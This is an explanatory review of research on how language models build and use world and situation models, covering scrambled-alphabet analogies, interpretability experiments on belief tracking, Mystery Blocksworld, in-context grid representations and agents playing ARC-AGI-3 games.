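An older debate concerned letter puzzles. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many such puzzles. Critics replied that the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data, so they made up new alphabets. Mystery Blocksworld similarly renames the actions in a planning puzzle to make the wording unfamiliar.

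Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols. People's advantage over the models was clearest on the simplest puzzles, where they averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 49%, 35% and 45% on these puzzles, and got much worse as the alphabet became stranger. On puzzles with an extra complication, such as a longer string or a reversed order, people scored 36% and GPT-3 scored 33%.

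Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation. Applying a rule in a scrambled alphabet requires finding each letter's position, and language models were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. This is good but not conclusive evidence that GPT-4 could often work out the rule but failed to apply it, because GPT-4 also wrote out its reasoning when it had code, and had to give only the answer when it didn't.

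Current models vary widely. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each, all in the same scrambled alphabet. Half the puzzles used neighbouring letters, and the rest used letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
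| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues scored 51.5% on the harder half, so four of the five models now score higher than people. But scores varied oddly between types of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the harder puzzles overall, so it could evidently use the new alphabet for most purposes, but it solved only 3% of those that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter.

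The best language models can now cope with an altered alphabet, despite earlier claims that language models can't. But this alphabet has been online for more than two years, so newer models may have been trained on it. Long and colleagues also note that they tested no others. A new alphabet would better test whether the models can handle an unfamiliar one.

### Are people pattern matching too?

Researchers often take errors caused by small changes in wording as proof that a language model is only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, checked whether people make the same errors. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems from a set of 433, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is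 "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

People averaged only 71%. Gemma-4-12b, the open model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61% and tended to do badly on the same categories of problem, with a correlation of 0.89. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Inattention can't fully explain people's mistakes, because when 70 new participants saw a problem again, their odds of getting it wrong were nearly four times as high if they had got it wrong the first time.

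Some differences were large. For example, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to changes in content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and others to changes in the relation, such as replacing north with south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the models' answers and people's much more than switching off the relation-sensitive ones. The researchers conclude that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, though they accept that either may also have abstract models of the world.

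Nearly everyone in the study made the mistake about stew. Errors of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a person or a language model lacks a situation model, although they are commonly used to argue that language models lack one.

The case for pattern matching is less convincing. In a three-sentence story, a reader expects the stove to matter, and may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. People use a stove to heat stew more often than to heat a cup of coffee, which could explain the difference. Someone who reads the story this way has built a situation model and added an event that the story left out. They would probably make the same assumption on a second reading, so the retest can't rule out this explanation.

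The study mainly tests for a rule that works the same way whatever objects are involved, but situation models need not work that way. In the Model Synthesis Architecture, the reasoner first recalls facts that seem relevant, and these differ for stew and coffee. The evidence from attention heads also doesn't show whether a system builds a situation model. A system that does would still need to know what is on the table, so switching off the heads that carry this information would damage its answers too.

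The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. They matched people less closely because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the models' internal workings, and the scores alone don't show whether they have better situation models or better-trained associations.

### Right and wrong answers for unexpected reasons

A language model can use a shortcut to answer correctly on a test that seems to require understanding. In one set of 18 problems, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories shared the causal structure of a third. Lewis and Mitchell found that it got 16 right when the correct story came first but only 11 when it came second, so testing only the first order would have made its reasoning look much better.

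Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. The Olmo2 model could report that the wine had ended up in the fridge and still favour the garage after "Marta thinks". It may have represented the wine's location correctly and failed to use it, or it may have produced the two answers through separate associations, with no shared representation. Researchers can rule out a shortcut by changing the order, the names or the verb, but only if they have already thought of it.

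## What happens inside a language model given new meanings and rules

Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it represents the wine's location but fails to use it. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which replaces the token's encoding, a long list of numbers, with a new one. Attention heads in the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each encoding. The final encoding of the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

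### Reading an encoding and changing it

Researchers read encodings with a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a fact about the text from the numbers in an encoding. For the wine stories, they could record the encoding of "wine" in a few hundred stories, train a probe to tell the fridge stories from the garage stories, and test it on new stories. If the probe does well, the encoding contains information about where the wine is, or about something correlated with its location, such as which place the story mentioned last.

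The model may still not use that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that decoding a fact from a network establishes an association, while the claim that the encoding controls the answer is about what would happen if someone changed the encoding. So researchers also steer the model by changing its encodings while it runs. They can copy an encoding from one story into another, push it in a chosen direction, or erase the part that a probe reads. If replacing the "fridge" part with a "garage" part changes the answer to "garage", the model was probably using that part.

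Steering can mislead too. Almost any large change may disrupt a model, so a drop in accuracy after an erasure means little unless a random change of the same size lowers accuracy less. Getting one particular answer that was predicted in advance is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

### Keeping track of who has what

A reasoner following the boat race has to attach the old oar to Elaine and not to Billy. Researchers call this binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) swapped a model's internal activations and checked which attributes it then gave to which entities. They found that models mark each entity and its attribute with a kind of matching label.

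Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, keeps track of what characters in a story believe. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for the second character, the second object and the second drink together. When a question asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model matches the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label for the second drink, then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

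The best evidence comes from an experiment with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the encoding of the prompt's last token from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea", so by then the encoding held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the first story. At that stage the encoding evidently held something like "the first drink", and the model then looked up which drink that was.

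A variant of the stories specifies whether one character can see the other's actions. The model then forms another label for who can see whom, and swapping that label changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other 2024 models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. But the main stories have only two characters and two objects, and the researchers used only stories that the model already answered correctly.

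Order is a less reliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models up to 20 pairs, such as "Ann loves pie", and asked who loved what. Position in the list controlled the answer for the first and last pairs, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. To compensate, the models also used the word in the question to find its partner, and a direct pointer to the answer word. A formula combining all three methods predicted the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. The pattern held in nine models from 2024, with 2 to 72 billion weights. In a race with 20 crews, such a model might therefore confuse a crew in the middle of the list with its neighbours.

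### One mechanism for beliefs, photographs and code

These mechanisms keep two people's facts apart. To represent a false belief, the model must also keep the old state of the world apart from the new one. This kind of separation isn't unique to minds and also occurs in photographs and computer programs. If someone photographs a room and then moves the lamp, the photograph still shows the lamp in its old place. In Python, the line "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when a changes. The line "b = a" only gives the list a second name, so b changes too.

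Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared these three cases (beliefs, photographs and code), mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and recorded how the answer shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when a belief differed from the facts, while later heads had the largest effect when the answer itself changed. The first pattern was much the same for photographs and code, which had correlations of 0.76 and 0.90 with the pattern for beliefs.

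The researchers then measured how these heads' outputs differ when a photograph is out of date, and added that difference while the model read belief stories. Adding this difference shifted the answers slightly more than adding the one measured on belief stories did. The difference measured on code had about three-quarters of the effect. Transfer to code was weaker, with the differences measured on beliefs and photographs having only 36% and 39% of the effect of the difference measured on code. Making the same changes to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

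The same heads also handle lists of numbers, so it is unlikely that the model simply memorised the plots of well-known false-belief stories. This overlap is also consistent with the Olmo2 model learning locations before beliefs. However, the stories follow just three templates, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether some further process is specific to beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found something similar in three small models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B. In their sentences, a cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting, in a dream, yesterday or in someone's belief. They looked for a few directions in the encoding that would switch the model from one colour to the other. Directions found for one kind of context also worked for the others, far better than random directions did.

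Another of their results fits less well with the idea of a single situation model. They added a rule that an object's colour decides who receives it. The directions that changed the model's answer about who should receive the object were different from those that changed its answer about the colour. If the model had a single representation of the object, both answers should depend on the same information. If larger models work this way too, that could explain Olmo2's conflicting answers about Marta's wine.

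### When "pick up" becomes "attack"

The words in all these stories keep their usual meanings, but those in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the puzzle Blocksworld, do not. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. The player can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The player unstacks C, puts it down, stacks A on C, and then stacks B on A.

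The disguised version keeps these rules and changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block with nothing on it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". According to the prompt, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and results in "pain", the new term for holding it. The plan for the tower now begins with feasting C from A. The prompt still contains every rule, but the ordinary meanings of the words don't help.

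In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave 300 four-block puzzles to a range of models. The last column shows the average length of each model's output on the disguised puzzles.

| Model | Released | Ordinary puzzles | Disguised puzzles | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2024 | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2024 | 40% | 2% | 1,142 |
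| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 92% | 18% | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2025 | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

The researchers focused on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They made 14 more disguises and recorded the model's encodings of the action words every 200 tokens as it reasoned. From each encoding they subtracted the average for all four actions, leaving what distinguished one action, such as "attack", from the other three. They then compared equivalent actions across disguises by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

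The encodings of equivalent actions grew more alike as the model reasoned. Similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically moved from examining single actions to chaining them into plans. Encodings from the ordinary puzzles changed in the same way, so the model isn't only compensating for strange vocabulary.

A comparison with QwQ-32B's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, shows that this ability doesn't come from training in reasoning. When the base model read the text QwQ-32B had written, its encodings changed in nearly the same way, only a little more slowly. But it solved none of the disguised puzzles itself. DeepSeek's model also developed shared encodings during its own reasoning, yet it solved only 8% of the puzzles. Good encodings of the actions are therefore not enough. A model also has to write the text that produces those encodings, and then find a plan.

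### How much the refined encodings help

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether the encodings matter by taking refined encodings from solved puzzles and blending them into new attempts between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, well before the model would normally have developed them. Accuracy rose from 33% to 43% with the original disguise. Encodings averaged over all the disguises generally worked better than those from the same disguise, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the particular word "attack".

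The rise to 43% is one of the largest gains, though, and comes from one disguise and the best of four layers. Averaged over 14 disguises, the statistically significant gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. These small gains are even less convincing because the researchers tried several layers.

The researchers' controls gave mixed results. Putting random numbers into early layers also raised accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading everyday meanings. In a smaller exploratory test, giving the refined encodings to the wrong actions in later layers helped about as much as giving them to the right ones. But subtracting the refined encodings lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. QwQ-32B probably uses these encodings, but the experiments don't show that they account for much of its success. The experiments could also understate the effect,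 because each change covered at most 2,000 tokens of a text that usually ran to about 16,000, which left plenty of text in which the model could rebuild what had been altered.

The choice of words made far more difference than the steering.

| Words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | QwQ-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
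| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

With the random letters at the bottom, QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the words back in only about 2,000 tokens. Some version of the disguised puzzle was probably in its training data. The researchers left this disguise out of their analysis of encodings, and they saw no sign that the model recognised the other disguises.

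They suggest that the model does worst when the new words already belong together, as gardening words do, because it has to ignore the relationships those words already have. This explains the top of the table well, but not why invented words such as "flixate", which have no everyday meaning to ignore, did worse than "illuminate" and "silence". A reasoner that used only the stated rules would score about the same with any vocabulary.

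### A grid that the model never sees

Mystery Blocksworld gives the model the rules, but in a harder kind of test the model has to work out the structure itself. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed unrelated words on the squares of a grid, took a random walk between neighbouring squares, and gave a language model only the resulting list of words. After enough steps, the model's encodings of the words reflected the layout of the grid.

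Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated this finding and then asked whether models can use what they have encoded. They measured the encodings in two ways. The first, normalised Dirichlet energy, is

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the encoding of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they aren't. It is the share of all the squared distances between words that lies between neighbours, so a lower value is better. The second measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two encodings with the number of steps between the two words on the grid.

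For example, three words in a row, "city", "wing" and "salt", might each be encoded as a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs add up to 6. The energy is the first sum divided by the second, or 0.33, and the distance correlation is 1. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, the energy rises to 0.83 and the correlation falls to −0.5.

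The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 3 (2025) and OLMo 2 13B (2024). In the first task, the models only had to name a possible next word in the walk. They did this reliably when the walk was in their own reply and they could continue it. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens before the reply, even though the encodings were equally good in both cases.

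The second task introduces a new rule. After the walk, the model gets pairs of words in which the second word is two squares below the first. It then gets a new word and has to name the one two squares below it. It can't copy the answer from the walk, because the walk moves only one square at a time. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models reached about 40% at best.

Even that score may depend little on the grid's layout. The rule pairs the eight words in the top two rows with the eight in the bottom two. The six example pairs contain 12 of the 16 words and the question contains another, which leaves three. A model that guessed among those three would be right a third of the time without using the layout.

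When Lepori and colleagues instead used a prompt that listed every word's position on this grid, some of the models scored above 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule, and their main difficulty was carrying the layout over from the walk to the example pairs. Consistent with this, the encodings of the same words reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues call an in-context representation deployable if it affects the model's response and inert if it doesn't. They conclude that the representations they studied are largely inert. Their evidence is indirect, because they found good encodings alongside bad answers but didn't erase the encodings to see whether the answers got even worse.

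They also tested four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. These did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, and hints about its size also helped. When asked what structure lay behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though that is much easier than placing each word on it. Far stronger reasoning models now exist, so these scores don't show the limits of current models.

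### Getting a model to use the grid

Other experiments have had more success with hidden grids. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each square of a 4-by-4 grid could produce any of four words, and the researchers kept some pairs of words from ever appearing together in the walk. The model still predicted these pairs when they connected neighbouring squares, so it must have learned more than a list of pairs. But it only had to continue the walk, which Lepori's models could also do. This required learning which words shared a square and which squares touched, but not the full layout.

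In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the two-step task. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and correct answer, with the words in new places. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested, including three sizes of Qwen3 from 2025 and models from the newer Gemma 4 family. It rose even when the demonstrations used a grid of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar prompt with at most three demonstrations, without success.

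A probe could read the grid from the encodings of the walk equally well with or without demonstrations, so the demonstrations didn't improve those encodings. But a probe trained on encodings formed without demonstrations did worse on encodings formed with them, and vice versa, so the information had moved to a different part of the encoding. With demonstrations, the words in the example pairs also reflected the grid better. Lepori and colleagues had found that the grid's representation was degraded in those words.

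Matsutani and colleagues then erased the part of the encodings from which the probe read the grid, and compared the damage with that from erasing a random part of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the grid was greater when the prompt included demonstrations. This is the best evidence so far that a representation with little effect on a model's output can become usable without any change to the model's weights.

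Demonstrations can also teach the model the same shortcut of guessing among leftover words, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of elimination explains part of the improvement. The erasure test is therefore more informative than the gain in accuracy. Demonstrations also raised scores on ARC puzzles, website tasks and Othello, but the researchers didn't examine the encodings in those tasks.

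### Why the two lines of research seem to disagree

Kharlapenko's group found that new encodings help a model solve problems, but Lepori's group found that models mostly don't use them. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The Blocksworld prompt states every rule, while the grid models had to infer the layout from hundreds of steps. In that way, Blocksworld is closer to the version of the grid task that lists the positions, which the models handled much better. The studies also used different models, and QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens on a typical disguised puzzle, whereas the open models in the grid study had to answer at once.

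Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Gemini and GPT-5 models also reasoned at length but still did badly on grids, and the Qwen3 models improved with demonstrations alone. A cleaner comparison would test the same models on both tasks, with the rules stated or hidden, and with or without written reasoning.

The two lines of research also differ less in their results than in their conclusions, because in both, models formed a suitable encoding more easily than they used it.

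### Whether the written reasoning is the situation model

A reasoning model solving a disguised puzzle writes down which blocks have province and what follows from feasting C. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that this text holds the state of the computation, but that people may not be able to read that state from it. Treating the text as the model's situation model could therefore be a mistake.

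They compare the model to someone alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In between they can read the board and add one word. Anything they want to keep has to go on the board. In symbols,

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model, which produces one token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end. In practice, models store some earlier calculations to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.

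The board doesn't necessarily show how the work was done. Suppose the task is to calculate the sixth number in a sequence where each number depends on all the earlier ones, and the board reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The first five numbers are needed to get 42, but they don't show how anyone calculated it. Someone could also add 10 to every number when writing it on the board and subtract 10 when reading it. The method would work just as well, but an observer who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models ignored details of their own written reasoning, or learned to give correct answers after irrelevant text.

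This view helps explain the comparison between QwQ-32B and its base model. A model computes its encodings from the text, so two closely related models given the same text should form similar ones. The situation model, if there is one, is then partly in the text and partly in the encodings. The text is of little use unless the model interprets "feast" correctly, and the encodings would not have developed without thousands of tokens of text.

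Researchers could test how much a model relies on the written part by editing it. If they changed a line from "C is on top of A" to "B is on top of A", a model that used the text as its record of the puzzle should carry the change through every later step. If it kept using the original arrangement, it might be relying on the puzzle statement instead, or using the line for something other than its plain meaning.

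A written record can also preserve a mistake. In Lepori and colleagues' tests, limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, but switching off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised Flash's scores sharply. They speculate that Flash's internal encodings of the walk were better than what it wrote down. If so, a model that misplaces a few words while writing out the grid may then apply the two-step rule correctly to the wrong layout.

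## How well AI agents model games whose rules they must discover

A player who misunderstands a game can discover the mistake on the next move by seeing what happens, whereas a mistake in a written record of a puzzle may go unnoticed until the final answer. A player can also choose moves to find something out, such as whether a wall is solid. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released on 25 March 2026, tests these abilities by giving players no instructions.

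Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and offers a few actions, such as moving or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The levels of a game share their basic rules and generally get harder. In one game, the player paints a canvas to match a pattern. In another, they translate strings of symbols using rules they can later edit.

The screen doesn't show everything that matters in a game. In one called tu93, a bar of 64 lit cells shrinks as the player uses up a hidden allowance of moves. After one move the bar has 63 cells, which fits any allowance from 43 to 127. After two moves it has 61, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51 (the actual allowance is 50). A player therefore needs a world model of the rules and a situation model of the current layout, including any hidden information that earlier moves have revealed.

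### Scoring moves against first-time players

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares an agent's number of actions with that of people playing the game for the first time. For each level l,

eₗ = min(115, 100 × (hₗ / aₗ)²),

where hₗ is roughly the median number of actions people took and aₗ is the number the agent took. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0. The game's score is the average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the percentage of this total weight that belongs to finished levels, and the final result is the average over all games.

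Here is a made-up game with three levels.

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 115 (400 without the cap) | 3 |

The agent scores (25 + 200 + 345) / 6 = 95 on the game. If it never finished level 3, it would score 225 / 6 = 37.5. According to The Decoder, the maximum score for a level was 100 at launch, so this agent would have scored 87.5 then. The current, higher cap lets an agent make up for slow levels with fast ones.

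Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes slow play. An agent that finishes only the first of six levels, with five times as many actions as people, scores 4/21 of a percent, or about 0.2%. An agent can therefore make some real progress and still score below 1%. People can solve all the games, but they typically score below 100% too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

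### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes how such models failed. They often identified an action's immediate effect correctly but didn't infer a general rule from it, or they misidentified the game as a familiar one. Some also cleared a level without learning anything they could use in the next.

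The table shows later scores on ARC Prize's 55 "semi-private" games, which are separate from the 25 that anyone can play. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compiled most of these scores. The Gemini 4 Argon scores and the first GPT-6.2 Astra score come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its observations, memory and tools. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize added in September, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

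| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.52% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best models have saturated the test when they can keep their reasoning, but not when they have only their notes. Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. On ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles supply worked examples of each rule, they score 81.7% and 78.1%. These two models evidently find it much easier to work out a rule from examples they are given than to find informative examples by acting. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since ARC-AGI-2 has no penalty for extra moves.

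### Keeping the reasoning between moves

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on these games despite having finished commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

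OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September showed an even bigger gap. To use Levy and colleagues' whiteboard comparison, the official harness wiped most of the board after every move, so the model had to keep rebuilding its situation model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives some indirect evidence of this rebuilding. In the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and reduced the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the same change made almost no difference, and every score from medium upwards was between 98.4% and 99.9%. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the model would otherwise have lost its earlier work.

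Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is better evidence of efficient learning than the overall score, because the cap on scores hides how far an agent is ahead.

### Astra's rules and shorthand

ARC Prize also read what Astra wrote as it played. Astra turned unfamiliar games into what ARC Prize calls compact symbolic world models. It expressed the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for each game to track the state and plan moves. For example, a player might write "key c opens door c", where c stands for any colour, and "R4 U2" for a plan to go four cells right and two up.

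A good shorthand leaves out details that make no difference, as a construal does, and can describe positions the player hasn't reached yet. Chandra and colleagues propose that people use roughly this kind of shorthand when they think about a social situation in a specialised language of thought. The earlier models that identified a local effect but not the general rule had no comparable shorthand to reuse on the next level.

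However, ARC Prize observed the text without running an experiment, so its account doesn't establish how much the shorthand contributed to Astra's play, or whether changing a written rule would have changed the moves that followed. Researchers can investigate these questions more rigorously when the agent writes its rules as a program, because they can run the program themselves.

### Writing the game as a program

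In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an agent write an executable world model, which is a Python program that simulates the game the agent is playing. The agent can compare this program with every frame the game has shown. In the Model Olympics study, a language model also wrote a program for each situation, but the story didn't contain the information needed to check the numbers the model invented.

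After each change to its program, Rodionov's agent runs a checker that replays the earlier moves in the program. It then uses the program to plan and carries out the plan in the game. If a frame differs from the prediction, execution stops, and the agent should treat the difference as an error in its model. The system also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the code. Many programs fit a small number of observations, and one made of special cases may reproduce every past move and still be useless on the next level.

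With GPT-5.5, the system fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%, with one playthrough per game. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. In the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games. Its two scores aren't strictly comparable because the games differ, but that difference could hardly explain such a large gap.

Lehmann and colleagues' system, Tycho, divides the program into four parts. One sets up the state at the start of a level, one updates it after an action, one draws the resulting grid, and one checks whether the level is won, lost or still in progress. The program may leave cells blank when the agent doesn't know what they will show. The rules are in effect the agent's world model, and the state that the program keeps from move to move is its situation model.

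In level 6 of tu93, the agent built a good construal of the level. It reduced the 4,096 cells on the screen to a map of 9 by 13 rooms with the hazards marked, and left the row showing the remaining moves blank. Searching this map produced a 13-move route that removed a hazard on the way, and the agent followed it to the goal.

The clearest example of revision comes from a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on a game in which the player puts coloured pieces into sockets. Mechanical pistons can carry pieces past barriers, and in earlier levels every piston had extended downwards. The agent's program kept that assumption in level 6, and a search of all 6,888 reachable states found no way to win. The agent then guessed from the pistons' positions that each one extends away from the surface it is attached to. Its new plan began with a move that was useful anyway and would also show which way the pistons extended.

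The guess was right, but the agent recorded that this confirmed only the direction, not whether a piston could carry a piece upwards. The twelfth move showed that it could, and the agent finished in 45 actions, compared with 132 for people. An agent that had only memorised "pistons go down" would have had no reason to try this plan. This agent changed one rule, kept the rest of its model and worked out the consequences, which is one sign of a constructed model rather than stored responses.

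### Four ways of maintaining a model

To find out whether such programs improve play, Lehmann and colleagues compared four policies on the 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.8 for each. The first, direct reasoning, did not require the player to maintain a program. In the second, the player wrote and edited the program itself. In the third, the player could ask a second agent, the builder, to write or repair it. In the fourth, the harness called the builder automatically at the start of a level, after a fatal mistake, and whenever the program failed a check. Only the player could make moves.

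The column for correct predictions shows how often a program that ran before a move correctly predicted every cell it filled in for the next frame.

| Policy | RHAE | Levels finished (of 183) | Correct predictions | Calls to the builder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 79.07 | 157 | | | $6,110 |
| Player writes the program | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 0 | $7,660 |
| Repair on request | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 147 | $6,510 |
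| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 1,192 | $9,020 |

Repairing the programs automatically after every failed check made them far more exact, as one would expect, but scored five points lower than repairing them on request.

An exact simulator can reproduce every move without including the goal, which is one reason it may not help. In the game sk48, the agent playing under repair on request had a program that repeatedly matched everything observed so far. The agent hadn't yet seen a level end, so it guessed the goal from pictures at the edge of the screen. Each guess gave a long plan that worked perfectly in the simulator but not in the game, and the agent spent 314 actions this way without finishing a level.

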